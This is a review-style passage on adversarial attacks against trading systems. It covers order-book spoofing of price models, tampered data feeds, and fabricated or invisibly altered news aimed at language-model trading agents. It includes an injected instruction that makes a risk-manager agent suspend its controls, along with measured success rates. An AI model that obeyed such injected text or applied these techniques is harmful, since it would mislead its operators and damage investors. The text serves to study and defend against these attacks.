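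### How a false order changes a prediction

When buyers want more shares than sellers are offering, the price often rises over the next few seconds. A simple model can measure this with the order-book imbalance:

$$I = \frac{B - S}{B + S}$$

The order imbalance is $I = (B - S)/(B + S)$, where $B$ is the number of shares in buy orders near the current price and $S$ is the number in sell orders, so $I$ ranges from −1 to 1. If a stock trades at about \$10 with $B = 3{,}000$ and $S = 5{,}000$, the imbalance is −0.25, and a model that predicts a price move of $4I$ cents predicts a fall of one cent.

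An attacker who wants to sell 1,000 shares now places a false order to buy 4,000 shares at $9.98, two cents below the best buying price. $B$ rises to 7,000, the imbalance becomes $2{,}000/12{,}000$, or about 0.17, and the model predicts a rise of 0.67 cents. A firm that trades on the prediction may pay the attacker a cent more per share than it otherwise would, which earns the attacker an extra $10. The attacker then cancels the false order.

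| Size of false buy order | Imbalance | Predicted move | Capital tied up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | −1.0 cents | $0 |
| 2,000 shares | 0 | 0 | $19,960 |
| 4,000 shares | 0.17 | +0.7 cents | $39,920 |
| 12,000 shares | 0.50 | +2.0 cents | $119,760 |
| 40,000 shares | 0.79 | +3.2 cents | $399,200 |

Increasing the order size has less and less effect, because the imbalance can never exceed 1. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) reports a similar pattern in a simulated market with ten traders who predict prices from the imbalance and 1,000 who don't. Spoofing harmed the ten, and larger false orders harmed them more, up to a limit.

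The attacker gets the capital back unless somebody accepts the false order. Suppose the genuine buy orders total 3,000 shares, split evenly between $10.00, $9.99 and $9.98. If someone sells 5,000 shares at any price down to $9.98, the sale uses up the genuine orders and fills 2,000 shares of the false one at $9.98. If the price then settles at $9.93, the attacker has lost $100. Since the scheme otherwise earns $10, it is profitable on average only if the chance of such a sale is below about 9%.

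Placing the false order further from the best price makes it less likely to be filled. This doesn't weaken the attack if the victim's model counts all nearby orders equally, as the one above does. In the *Learning Not to Spoof* simulation, the false order's distance from the best price made no difference within the range tested. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) reports a compatible result for real cryptocurrency order books. It uses a neural network to estimate how a hypothetical order would shift the expected price move, and finds that an order can have an effect without being at the best price.

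### Attacks on models of Nasdaq stocks

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, tested false orders against more complicated models, using Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. The models tracked the average of the ten best buying and ten best selling prices, weighted by the number of shares at each. They used one minute of this average, recorded 100 times a second, to predict whether it would rise, fall or stay about the same ten seconds later.

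The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Goldblum and colleagues note that even profitable models typically beat simple baselines by only a few percentage points.

The attacker in these tests could add whole shares at any of the twenty prices but could not commit more than $100,000. A program used the model's gradients to choose the orders and stopped as soon as the prediction became wrong. The table gives the results for a neural network with four hidden layers.

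| | Ford | General Electric | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without false orders | 36.6% | 36.9% | 35.7% |
| Accuracy with random orders worth over $2 million | 33.1% | 33.7% | 34.4% |
| Accuracy under attack | 7.2% | 9.9% | 27.6% |
| Average capital needed | $24,055 | $23,853 | $49,556 |
| False orders as a share of the order book | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2.4% |

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that random orders barely impair the models, but for this network, random orders removed nearly all of the advantage over guessing on Ford and General Electric. The optimised orders were more useful to an attacker, who could exploit a model that is right only 7% of the time.

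The false order in the worked example was half as large as all the nearby genuine orders combined, while these attacks needed only 0.4% of the order book for Ford and General Electric and 2.4% for Nvidia. One reason they could be smaller is that the attacker could adjust thousands of inputs at once, each in the direction that did the most damage. Another is probably that the models never assigned high confidence to their predictions, so small changes to the inputs were enough to change the predictions.

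Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford. An attacker with $100,000 could order about 11,000 Ford shares but only 555 Nvidia shares. Orders have to be for whole shares, so the attacker could not make the fine adjustments that worked on Ford.

### Orders fixed in advance

No real attacker could have carried out those attacks, because the program was given the whole minute of market data before it chose the first order, along with the correct prediction and full access to the model. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also computed a single sequence of orders from past data and added it to minutes that had not been used to compute it. They designed the sequence to produce one particular prediction, and they tested sequences computed on one model against others.

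The table shows how often the attack worked on Ford stock. It counts only cases in which the model's original prediction was correct and differed from the one the attacker wanted. The false orders made up about 1% of the order book.

| Model under attack | Orders computed on the linear model | Orders computed on the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Neural network | 23.8% | 36.1% |
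| Recurrent network, which reads the minute step by step | 31.2% | 40.5% |

The recurrent network looked the most robust when attackers used its own gradients, but it was the easiest to fool with orders computed on other models. Its gradients seem to have been little help in finding orders that would fool it, which made the model look safer than it was. A firm that tested its model only with attacks based on that model's own gradients could wrongly conclude that it was robust.

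The program also produced spoofing attacks without being given any information about how human manipulators behave. Some of its attacks concentrated on the outer edge of the order book, where trades are least likely. The fixed sequences alternated between false buy and sell orders to create a brief dip or peak in the average price, and the models predicted that the price would reverse. The United States banned spoofing in 2010 and has prosecuted traders for it, so anyone who did this deliberately would face legal as well as financial risk.

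A trading algorithm may also learn to manipulate the market without anyone intending it. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) argue in *Spoofing and Manipulating* that conditions on Nasdaq encourage learning algorithms to do so. A price-prediction model could therefore encounter misleading orders from an ordinary competitor whose software learned to place them because they were profitable.

### Tampering with the data feed

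An attacker who can alter market data before it reaches the victim doesn't have to place any orders. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020) imagine this attacker as a dishonest broker, someone who has hacked a broker, or an intruder on the connection between the broker and a trading program.

Nehemya and colleagues trained three neural networks on minute-by-minute data for S&P 500 stocks from late 2017. Each network used the latest 25 minutes to predict whether the price would rise or fall over the next five, and was right about two-thirds of the time. They then used 120 samples from three days in January 2018 to compute a single pattern of price changes that would make a network predict a rise. They added this pattern to data from the following six weeks, which changed prices by about 0.02%, or 3.6 cents on a typical $141 share.

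With the adversarial pattern applied, the networks predicted a rise in more than 92% of cases on average. That figure overstates the pattern's effect, because the price rose in half of the test samples and the networks would have predicted many of those rises anyway. The pattern flipped about 40% to 44% of the predictions, depending on the stock's price, while random changes of the same size flipped 16% to 18%. The pattern was least effective in a week of steep market falls in February 2018, when a prediction of rising prices was presumably harder to produce.

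A pattern computed on one network worked almost as well on the other two, with success rates of 93% to 95% on IBM and Apple stock. Nehemya and colleagues think this is because all three networks shared the code that prepares the data. The result suggests that traders who use the same open-source software may be vulnerable to the same attack, but it's weak evidence about firms that write their own.

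In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies*, Faghan, Piazza and colleagues (2020) used full knowledge of two reinforcement-learning traders' internals to attack them. One was a simple agent that traded one share at a time on Russian stock data, and the attacker changed only the most recent minute of its input. The fast gradient sign method changed the agent's decision in 66% of attempts, and a slower method that looks for smaller changes did so in 41%.

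The other agent came from TensorTrade, an open-source framework that people use for real trading. It chose among 181 actions, and an attack counted as successful only if it changed the type of action, for example from buying to selling. Both methods succeeded in 6 of roughly 240 attempts when they attacked at every step. Attempts to force one exact action never succeeded, though some produced an action of the right type. Faghan and colleagues conclude that both agents are sensitive even to weak attacks, but their counts support this much better for the simpler agent.

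Faghan and colleagues also found that delaying the data by one time step could hurt performance. An attacker could cause a delay by flooding the connection, without knowing anything about the model. They cite a 2018 security review by Hernandez in which 64% of the trading applications examined sent login or trading data over unencrypted channels. That would have made such an attack plausible against some private investors at the time, but it doesn't show how well protected professional feeds are today.

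More recent work has confirmed that altered price histories can distort larger models' forecasts. In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) trained a network on ten years of daily prices for 360 large US companies to forecast 20 days of prices from the previous 100. Luszczynski designed attacks on the forecast's slope, because raising the whole forecast would leave the trend unchanged and be of little use to an attacker. The attacks doubled the slope, and a separate network used to distinguish real inputs from altered ones was right only 57% of the time.

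The attacker again had full knowledge of the model. The scenario is also weak because anyone can look up past daily prices and notice a discrepancy. Nehemya and colleagues suggest comparing several brokers' feeds in a similar way, but point out that this costs money and that untampered feeds sometimes differ because of delays and errors.

### Simulated markets in which traders react

A market simulation can include how other traders respond, which a backtest leaves out. Wang and Wellman built a simulated market in which some traders ignore the order book and others learn from it. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) developed it further in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*. The traders who learn from the order book use recent trades and orders to estimate the chance that an order at each price will succeed, then choose the price with the highest expected gain.

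The manipulator keeps an order for 200 units just below the best buying price. The simulated market otherwise holds an average of only 12 units on each side with 28 traders and 30 with 65 traders. The learning traders treat the order as real demand, and the price rises. When Wang and colleagues kept the false order in place for most of the session, the learning traders together lost an average of 184 units of money in the smaller market and 238 in the larger one. The traders who ignored the order book gained a little.

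Wang and colleagues found that spoofing added little to the manipulator's profit. They compared a strategy of buying one unit cheaply and selling it later with the same strategy plus a false order between the purchase and the sale.

| | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without spoofing | 201.8 | 46.3 |
| Profit with spoofing | 206.1 | 50.5 |
| Increase | 2% | 9% |

A manipulator who traded more than one unit might have earned more. But the simulation removes the risk that another trader fills the false order, because the manipulator can react infinitely fast and the other traders place orders for only one unit each. Including the risk from the worked example could easily erase a gain of 2%.

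Wang and colleagues also let the traders change their strategies once spoofing had begun. Fewer then used the order book, but in most of the simulated markets some continued because they still gained more from its information than they lost by being misled. This suggests that spoofing would not drive away all the traders it exploits. Spoofing also happens in real markets. Wang and colleagues cite research by Lee and others, who used Korea Exchange records that identified individual accounts and found that investors tried to skew the order book by placing orders that had little chance of trading.

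Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that spoofing was much less profitable, and did less harm to other traders, in simulated markets with high liquidity, where people can trade large amounts without moving the price much. The big stocks used in the backtests may therefore be among the least profitable to spoof.

In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023) trained an attacker to harm a particular trading agent by trading in the same simulated market. The attacker had no access to the victim's code or design, but it received each of the victim's decisions and the resulting profit. The researchers tested it against three victims, including one that an industrial partner had developed.

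The attacker reduced the victims' returns by 64% to 95% on average. Only 10% to 18% of the losses came from direct trades between attacker and victim, so most came from changes the attacker made to the order book. But the attacker also lost 14% to 43% of its own starting budget, and it lost the most against the industrial agent.

Ataiefard and Hemmati conclude that the attacker spent much less than the victim lost. Their definitions don't support that comparison, because they measure the victim's loss as a percentage of its returns and the attacker's as a percentage of its whole budget. Suppose both start with $100,000 and the industrial agent would normally earn $1,000 in a day. Cutting its returns by 67% costs it $670, while losing 40% of the budget costs the attacker $40,000. Only an attacker who could profit some other way, or who strongly wanted to hurt a rival, would accept that loss.

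### What a replay cannot show

The studies give the attacker quite different powers, and only two of those in the table let other traders react.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Do other traders react? | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues | Their own orders | No | Wrong predictions |
| Nehemya and colleagues | Prices sent to the victim | No | Predictions of a rise |
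| Faghan and colleagues | Data sent to the victim | No | Changed decisions, reward and wealth |
| Luszczynski | Past prices sent to the victim | No | Slope of the forecast |
| Wang and colleagues | Their own orders, which never fill | Yes | Everyone's profits |
| Ataiefard and Hemmati | Their own trades, with a view of the victim's decisions | Yes | The victim's returns and the attacker's losses |

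In a replay, the recorded trades go on as if the false order had never existed. On a real exchange, some traders might follow a false buy order and push the price up further, which would help the attacker. Others might sell to the attacker, or a market maker might cancel its quotes and leave the false order exposed.

The cost of an attack is hard to estimate from historical data. Goldblum and colleagues put the average cost at less than $1, excluding fees. They assume that a false order fills completely as soon as the records show any trade at its price, and that the price then rises about as often as it falls. But a false buy order is most likely to fill when somebody is selling heavily, which is also when the price is most likely to keep falling, so the real cost would probably be higher.

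The attacker's speed also matters. Nehemya and colleagues argue that attacks through the order book work only for stocks with little trading, because in a busy market the book can change completely before the false orders arrive. But Goldblum and colleagues had trouble with Nvidia partly because its trading volume was about a fifth of Ford's and each false share made a larger, coarser change. Together, these findings leave a fairly narrow range of suitable stocks, whose share prices are low enough for fine adjustments and whose trading is slow enough for the attacker to keep up.

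The victim's model is another unknown. In the tests of transfer between models, the same researchers built both the attacked model and the substitute, trained them on the same data and gave them the same kind of input. A real firm's model might ignore orders far from the best price, wait to see whether an order lasts, or combine the order book with news. Using news would let an attacker attack the model through text as well. Ataiefard and Hemmati assume that the attacker can see the victim's decisions because many platforms publish trades. But published trades usually don't identify the trader, so the attacker would first have to work out which orders came from the victim.

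An attacker who controls the data feed avoids some of these problems. They can change prices directly, show the false prices only to chosen victims, and avoid placing orders that others could fill. But this takes an intrusion or a dishonest broker, and someone with that access might do better by stealing the victim's orders or trading from the victim's account. Nehemya and colleagues measured only predictions, so their experiment doesn't show what the attacker would earn from a misled trading program.

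Work from 2026 has not closed these gaps. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, still uses the experiment by Goldblum and colleagues as its example of an order-book attack. It treats transferring an attack from a substitute model as the realistic approach when the victim's model is secret. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) trains market makers against an adversary in a market where trades move prices. The adversary represents changes in the market environment, such as different patterns of incoming orders, rather than a trader trying to deceive the market maker, so a market maker that copes with difficult conditions could still be fooled by orders designed for its model.

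Researchers also can't easily run a live experiment to find out how real traders respond to a false order. They would have to place an order on an exchange while intending to cancel it, which is spoofing.

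## Experiments on language-model trading agents

A social media post may be enough to mislead a trading agent that reads the news, whereas an attacker who tries to mislead a price-prediction model through the order book has to risk their own money. Researchers have tested attacks on news-reading agents in backtests and simulations, with success rates from 0% to 100%.

Before there were language-model trading agents, Xie, Wang and colleagues fooled stock-prediction models by adding a slightly reworded tweet to the tweets the models read (*A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, 2022).

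### From a headline to an order

A simple trading agent calls a language model once for each decision. Software assembles a prompt from the trading policy, recent prices, indicators calculated from those prices, the account's cash and holdings, and the day's news. The model replies in a fixed format with an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. Ordinary code then sends the order to the broker.

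Suppose a stock at $200 has been rising, the account has $20,000 to spend, and the agent's policy is to follow trends. The agent responds with an order to buy 80 shares. A prompt injection hidden in the news might tell the agent to ignore the policy and sell, but this conflicts with the rest of the prompt, so a well-trained model may reject it.

A false report that a company's chief executive has been arrested contains no instruction. The agent's policy is to take news into account, and its owner would want it to react if the report were true. The agent can therefore follow its policy correctly and still make the trade the attacker wanted, much as human traders did after the 2013 Associated Press hoax.

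An agent can't tell that a report is false from its wording, so it has to check the report's source or whether anyone else has confirmed it. Wang and Saxena's earlier review of 15 academic systems, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), found no agent that did both.

### Headlines altered invisibly

In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) attacked a system in which the language model only reads headlines. The model matches each headline to a company and scores the headline's tone from −1 to 1. A program averages the scores over a day and then over a week, and combines the result with a price forecast from a separate neural network. In a backtest from February 2024 to April 2025, the system traded ten large US stocks with $1 million and returned 19.2% after trading costs. A version that used only the price forecast returned 7.9%.

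One attack replaces letters in a company's name with letters from another alphabet that look the same. The model then fails to recognise the company, and the headline doesn't count toward the company's score. This worked on 99% of headlines with FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text. The other attack adds a negative phrase that people reading the web page can't see but the model still receives. It reversed the tone of 66% of headlines.

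Rizvani and colleagues ran about 8,000 trials, each altering one company's headlines on a single day, to cover every company and day. The return fell by an average of 3.7 percentage points with the look-alike letters and 3.2 points with the hidden phrase. The paper's most prominent figure, a drop of 17.7 points, comes from the worst trial, which altered news about Tesla on 28 February 2024. Altering Nvidia's headlines a day later raised the return by 4.6 points. An attacker could hardly know in advance on which day an attack would do the most damage. These returns cover all 14 months, although the paper's abstract calls them annual.

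Even the average losses are surprisingly large. Removing all news from the system lowered the return by 11.3 points, yet hiding one company's headlines for one day lowered it by about a third as much. A changed trade alters how much cash and stock the account holds, which affects later trades, so two runs can diverge for reasons largely unrelated to the headline. If the original run was lucky, almost any disturbance would lower its return on average. Making small random changes to one day's trades would show how much of the loss comes from this divergence.

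The choice of language model made a big difference:

| Model | Headlines matched to the right company | Matched after the look-alike attack | Average change in return, up or down | Return without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O3 | 97% | 88% | 0.5 points | 16.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 50% | 2.0 points | 15.8% |
| FinLLaMA | 91% | 11% | 3.9 points | 19.5% |
| FinBERT | 90% | 1% | 4.5 points | 19.2% |

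Rizvani and colleagues attribute O3's performance to its ability to reason before it answers. But O3 Pro, which spends longer reasoning, matched only 46% of the altered headlines, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

Cleaning the text is a more dependable defence against this attack. A filter that converted the look-alike letters back stopped it every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. An attacker could still use substitutions not on the filter's list, and hidden text needs a separate check.

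### Who could alter a headline?

The attacker has to change the headline before the trading system receives it. Rizvani and colleagues suggest this could be done by a dishonest editor, by an intruder between the publisher and the trading firm, or, much less plausibly, by someone tampering with headlines at a news vendor. They examined four popular programs for collecting text from web pages. Three kept hidden text, and none converted look-alike letters by default.

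In September 2025, 83 people in financial technology were invited to take a survey on whether they considered the threat realistic, and 27 responded. Twelve of the respondents worked in asset management and eight at hedge funds.

| Question | Answers from the 27 practitioners |
|---|---|
| How common is AI in sentiment analysis or news-driven trading in your industry? | About 70% said somewhat common, common or very common |
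| Do you use AI to score the tone of news, or plan to? | 9 said yes |
| Who prepares the news data? | 16 named data providers, 10 an in-house team (several answers allowed) |
| Could manipulated news mislead an AI system into a wrong trade? | 9 said very realistic, 15 somewhat realistic, 2 not realistic, 1 unsure |

The last question asked about manipulated news in general, so the answers are at least as much evidence about fabricated stories as about invisible letters. Most respondents also get their news from data providers, which the researchers consider the least likely route for an attack. The sample is small, and people interested in the subject may have been more willing to respond.

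### Fabricated news on 15 stocks

Wang and Saxena gave their attacker much less access. The attacker could post publicly but couldn't alter anyone else's text, see the agent's prompt or query its model. Their main agent made each decision with one call to GPT-4o-mini, the kind of small, cheap model they expect private investors to use.

In one experiment, researchers wrote 25 false news items and tested each one ten times on each of 15 US stocks, for 3,750 runs. Another 3,000 runs used instruction-style attacks.

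| Attack | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A false hard fact, such as an arrest | 79% |
| A false panel of technical indicators | 65% |
| One claim that seems to come from several sources | 62% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| A vague claim about market sentiment | 51% |
| All fabricated information | 62% |
| All instruction-style attacks | 14% |

A quarter of the instruction-style runs used attacks meant to make the agent misuse tools, but the agent had none. Excluding these runs raises the 14% figure to 16%, still far below the figure for fabricated news.

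An attack counted as successful if the agent chose a different action or number of shares than it had without false news. This measure is generous, because an agent picking at random among buying, selling and holding would change its action two-thirds of the time. Wang and Saxena therefore reran the agent 150 times without false text, using the same randomness setting as in the attacks, and its decision never changed.

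The changes were also mostly in the direction the attacker intended. Another 990 runs used false reports of specific events such as takeovers, share buybacks and regulatory rulings. The agent changed its decision in 543 runs, and in 474 of those it made the trade the report was designed to cause. In another 60, the agent responded to bad news by cancelling a planned purchase but did not sell. The remaining nine changes went in the opposite direction.

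Two reports of about 30 words changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. One described a chief executive's arrest, the other a finance chief who had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. Neither named a company, so the agent might have connected them to the stock only because of where the software placed them. Wang and Saxena added the company's stock symbol to the reports and got the same result.

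The attack still worked every time when the false report was mixed with up to 240 other headlines on three stocks. But those headlines were made-up market commentary, and none contradicted the report. Including a denial from the company would make the test much harder.

The evidence is weaker than the number of runs suggests, because all 3,750 runs used the same trading day and so tested changes to just 15 original decisions. Even if those decisions were independent, 15 successes out of 15 would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%. The experiment also did not test a harmless paragraph in place of the false one, which would show whether extra text alone can change a decision.

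### Named sources and urgent wording

Changing a few words of the false report keeps the amount of text nearly constant. When Wang and Saxena removed the source of the arrest report, or the words that made it sound urgent, the success rate fell from 100% to 0%, even though the claim itself was the same. Adding a phrase saying the report was unconfirmed lowered the success rate by 60% to 80%.

This suggests that the agent reacts to signs of credibility that anyone can imitate. Genuine breaking news has the same signs, so a filter that removed them would also make the agent ignore real events. But each version of a report was tested only five times, on a single stock and with almost no randomness, so the drop from 100% to 0% could reflect one borderline decision. Wang and Saxena also cite research in which the claimed publisher made no difference to models that make forecasts from news.

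The agent's decisions depended on which company a report was about. When the researchers used a report about one company to attack the stock of another, only 7% of decisions changed, and most of those involved related companies, such as two cloud providers. An attacker therefore has to write a separate post for each stock.

### What the agent already planned to do

On the day of the main test, the agent planned to buy five of the stocks and leave the other ten alone. False indicator panels changed 91% of its decisions on the ten but only 12% on the five. The panels imitated signals to buy, so they had little effect on stocks the agent already planned to buy. False hard facts changed decisions in both groups, including every decision to buy.

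The same effect helps explain why false good news often changed more decisions than false bad news. A report of unexpectedly high earnings changed 71% of decisions, while one of disappointing earnings changed 22%. An agent that owns none of a stock and doesn't plan to buy any can respond to bad news by doing nothing, and the attack then counts as a failure.

Attacks on agents that already owned the stock never succeeded, but this is weak evidence that those agents were safe. They had decided to sell before the false news arrived, so its advice to sell could not change their decision.

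A more cautious trading policy gave partial protection. Wang and Saxena tested aggressive and conservative settings on five stocks, and attacks succeeded on average 70% of the time with the aggressive setting and 28% with the conservative one. The conservative agent ignored every false report about the three stocks it did not plan to buy, but 70% of attacks worked on the two it did plan to buy.

### Larger models

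Wang and Saxena then tried two larger models on five stocks, using two false hard facts and three other fabricated items.

| Model | Changed by false hard facts | Changed by a false indicator panel | Average for all five items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 60% | 45% |

GPT-4o could check the false panel against the real indicators in its prompt, but nothing in the prompt would contradict an arrest. Wang and Saxena conclude that a stronger model is no defence, because GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o overall. That seems too pessimistic for the most effective attack, hard facts, which succeeded less than half as often against GPT-5 as against GPT-4o. But the test used only five stocks, so a different result on one would change these success rates a lot.

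The effect also depended on how the software presented the false item. In most tests, the item came at the end of the news and was labelled as adversarial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled item, but when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines at the top of the feed, they changed 46% of its decisions. The rate for GPT-4o-mini rose from 34% to 60%, while the rates for two other models hardly changed. Testing with labelled attacks can therefore make a cautious model look much safer than it is.

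### Debate, review and voting

Some trading systems divide a decision among several agents. Wang and Saxena compared three arrangements on eight stocks, with 200 attacks on each.

| Arrangement | Decisions changed, compared with a single agent's normal decisions | Compared with the arrangement's own normal decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | Same |
| Three analysts debate, then a trader decides | 74% | 84% |
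| News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 28% | 31% |
| Three analysts report to an aggregator, which briefs a trader | 9% | 10% |

In the debate, the analysts repeated the false story to one another until it looked like a consensus. The aggregator instead weighed it against the other analysts' assessments and gave the trader a cautious summary. The false story still appeared in at least one agent's output in every run, so the protection came from the trader not acting on it.

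With the aggregator, the trader might be just as cautious about true stories. It traded only one of the eight stocks when there was no false news, and the experiment included no genuine report of a sudden arrest. An agent that ignores all surprising news would be safe from this attack but of little use for trading on news.

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* that the best arrangement of agents depends on whether the attacker wants them to buy or sell. They had three analysts vote on whether to buy, sell or hold. With analysts based on GPT-4.1 models, false news made the group sell on only 0.7% of the days when it would otherwise have bought or held. The rate was 44% when the attacker wanted the group to buy.

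The difference comes from the other analysts' existing views. If one honest analyst favours buying and the attacker fools another into agreeing, two of the three votes are for buying and the attack succeeds. At least one honest analyst already favoured buying on about 45% of the days the attacker could affect. Fooling two analysts raised the success rate to 69%. Voting therefore offers little protection when the analysts disagree, or when they all read the same false story.

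### Attackers with more access

Na and colleagues also tested a larger team of agents, playing analysts, researchers, traders and a risk manager, on four US stocks and Bitcoin in the first quarter of 2026. An outside attacker who replaced 10% of the news articles got the desired trade in 19% to 22% of cases. Hiding instructions in 10% of the social media posts succeeded in 24% to 30% of cases.

An attacker inside the system did much better by targeting the risk manager. Text that told the risk manager to suspend its controls worked 96% to 99% of the time, because the risk manager made the final decision and no other agent checked it. Rewriting the trader's instructions worked only 14% to 18% of the time, perhaps because the risk manager could still reject the trader's proposals.

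*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of subtle misinformation. The program makes small edits to real news, such as changing a number or a cause, and keeps the versions that stay close to the original and escape a detector. It learns from which earlier edits changed the trading agent's decisions. It can also add text to the agent's instructions to make the agent overconfident or averse to losses.

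The finance-specific attack changed 16 of the agent's 60 daily decisions about Bitcoin (27%), only three more than an existing program for attacking general-purpose language models. Giving the agent a summary of recent price patterns and what had followed similar ones in the past reduced the number of changed decisions from 16 to 11.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker control over parts of the trading system, including the news feed, the prompts and the records of what the agent owned. Over one month of US stock prices, false news cut one agent's return from 11.6% to 5.3%. Another agent lost 61% of its money when false records still listed a stock it had already sold. It kept selling, and the system allowed it to sell shares it didn't have, which is a bet that the price will fall.

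An ordinary check of the agent's records against the broker's would probably have revealed this error. An attacker who can change those records may also be able to place orders directly, so the result is better evidence of the damage bad records can do than of what an outsider could achieve.

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) traces the effect of negative social media posts through a team of agents. The posts lowered returns and could cause large shifts in the beliefs of the analyst agents and the coordinating agent. Some team structures dampened the effect, though the experiments covered only a few assets and time periods.

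| Study | What the attacker can do | What counts as the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizvani and colleagues | Alter one company's headlines for a day | Change in return over 14 months | Average loss of 3.2 to 3.7 points |
| Wang and Saxena | Post in public | Any change in the decision | 62% with false news, 14% with instructions |
| Na and colleagues, outside attacker | Plant 10% of articles or posts | Change to the trade the attacker wants | 19–22% with false news, 24–30% with instructions |
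| Na and colleagues, inside attacker | Tamper with one agent's prompt | Change to the trade the attacker wants | 14–99%, depending on the agent |
| Liu and colleagues | Edit news, learn from the agent's decisions, add to its instructions | Any change in the decision | 27% |
| Yan and colleagues | Control the feed, prompts or records | Return over one month | From a small gain to a 61% loss |
| *Contagion on the Trading Floor* | Add negative social media posts | Changes in beliefs and returns | Lower returns, with less effect on some teams |

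### Why the success rates differ

Part of the difference is in the arithmetic. Wang and Saxena count any changed decision. Na and colleagues count only changes to the attacker's chosen trade $t$, and leave out cases in which the agent would have made that trade anyway:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{cases with clean decision} \neq t \text{ and attacked decision} = t}{\text{cases with clean decision} \neq t}$$

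Suppose an attacker wants an agent to sell, and the agent makes ten decisions:

| Decision without attack | Number | Decisions under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 5 | 2 sell, 1 buy, 2 hold |
| Buy | 3 | 1 sell, 2 hold |
| Sell | 2 | 2 sell |

Six of the ten decisions changed, a 60% success rate by the broader measure. By the stricter measure, the attacker turned three of eight decisions into sales, a 38% success rate.

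However, this can't explain most of the gap between the two studies. If Wang and Saxena had counted only exact matches with the intended trade, the success rate of their event reports would have fallen from 55% to 48%, still more than twice the rate Na and colleagues found for false news.

The number of agents probably matters more. In both studies, a single agent was easy to manipulate, with attack success rates of 75% and 70%, and most teams were harder to manipulate. The content of the news also matters. A chief executive's arrest is a strong reason to sell, while Liu and colleagues had to keep their edits close to the original story. That may be why their attacker changed fewer decisions than Wang and Saxena's, despite having more access.

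The studies disagree about hidden instructions, which were much less effective than false news against the single agent but at least as effective against the team. The single agent had a trading policy that conflicted with the instructions, whereas the team's social media analyst only had to summarise posts, so there may have been less to stop it from repeating the instructions. The two attacks are also hard to compare within the team, because they went to different analysts and the difference in their success rates was not statistically significant.

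### Changed decisions and lost money

A changed decision doesn't necessarily cost the victim anything. Na and colleagues calculated how each changed decision affected a $100,000 portfolio. The attack on the risk manager almost always succeeded, but the typical successful attack didn't change the portfolio's value, because telling an agent to sell a stock it doesn't own has no effect if it can't sell short. The average loss was $43 per attempt. Sustained attacks did more harm, erasing the voting team's 12-point advantage over simply holding the assets.

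In a two-month backtest by Wang and Saxena, some of the attacked agents made money. Repeated false reasons to buy led an agent with $10,000 of its own and $10,000 borrowed to put about $16,000 into the attacker's chosen stock. Prices happened to rise, and the agent ended up $1,309 better off on average. Repeated reports of an arrest cost it $309. To profit from either attack, the attacker would have to trade on their own account, which this attacker can't do.

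Returns in these backtests are a poor measure of how well an attack worked. In the Bitcoin experiment, the agent earned 23.5% without false news, 22.3% under the most successful attack, and up to 52.7% under weaker ones. The model may also have learned during training how prices moved in the test period. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which trading agents' risk-adjusted returns fell by 51% to 62% once the test moved past the end of the training data. Na and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only on later data.

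### Real orders, crowds of agents and newer models

None of these attacks involved a real order. The experiments used historical prices, so they don't show how far a fabricated story would move a stock, or whether an attacker could buy and sell at the prices needed to profit. Wang and Saxena used a general formula, not measurements, to estimate that a single misled agent would lose $5 to $20 to price impact on a thinly traded stock.

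They worry more about thousands of agents that read the same post and trade at once. Their evidence for a common reaction is that the same false reports changed 46% to 72% of decisions across four models from three companies. But each agent traded alone, and its response depended heavily on what it already planned to do, which is a reason to expect varied reactions. Real accounts hold different stocks and follow different policies, so some agents might sell on a false report while others do nothing or buy at the lower price. A simulated market with many agents could test this.

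The newest models are also untested, and results from older models are a poor guide to how they would perform. GPT-5 was far worse than o3 at resisting altered headlines. It resisted false facts better than GPT-4o but did worse than GPT-4o with false indicators. Access to other sources may matter more than which model the agent uses. The agent in Wang and Saxena's main tests had no tools, so even a much more capable model could not have checked whether anyone else was reporting the arrest.

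## The record of cyberattacks on power grids

Attackers have cut off electricity in Ukraine and wrecked control equipment in Poland. Public accounts of these attacks don't describe anyone deceiving a machine learning model. Where these accounts give details, the attackers got in with working passwords, then sent commands to the equipment or destroyed it.

| Attack | What the attackers reached | What they did | Effect on customers |
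|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Control systems of three distribution companies | Opened breakers remotely | About 225,000 lost power for several hours |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | A transmission substation | Reportedly used malware built for grid equipment | Power outage |
| Ukraine, April 2022 | An energy company | Tried to install a newer version of that malware | None reported, because defenders stopped the attack |
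| Poland, December 2025 | Substations of at least 30 wind and solar farms | Disabled controllers and communication devices | None |
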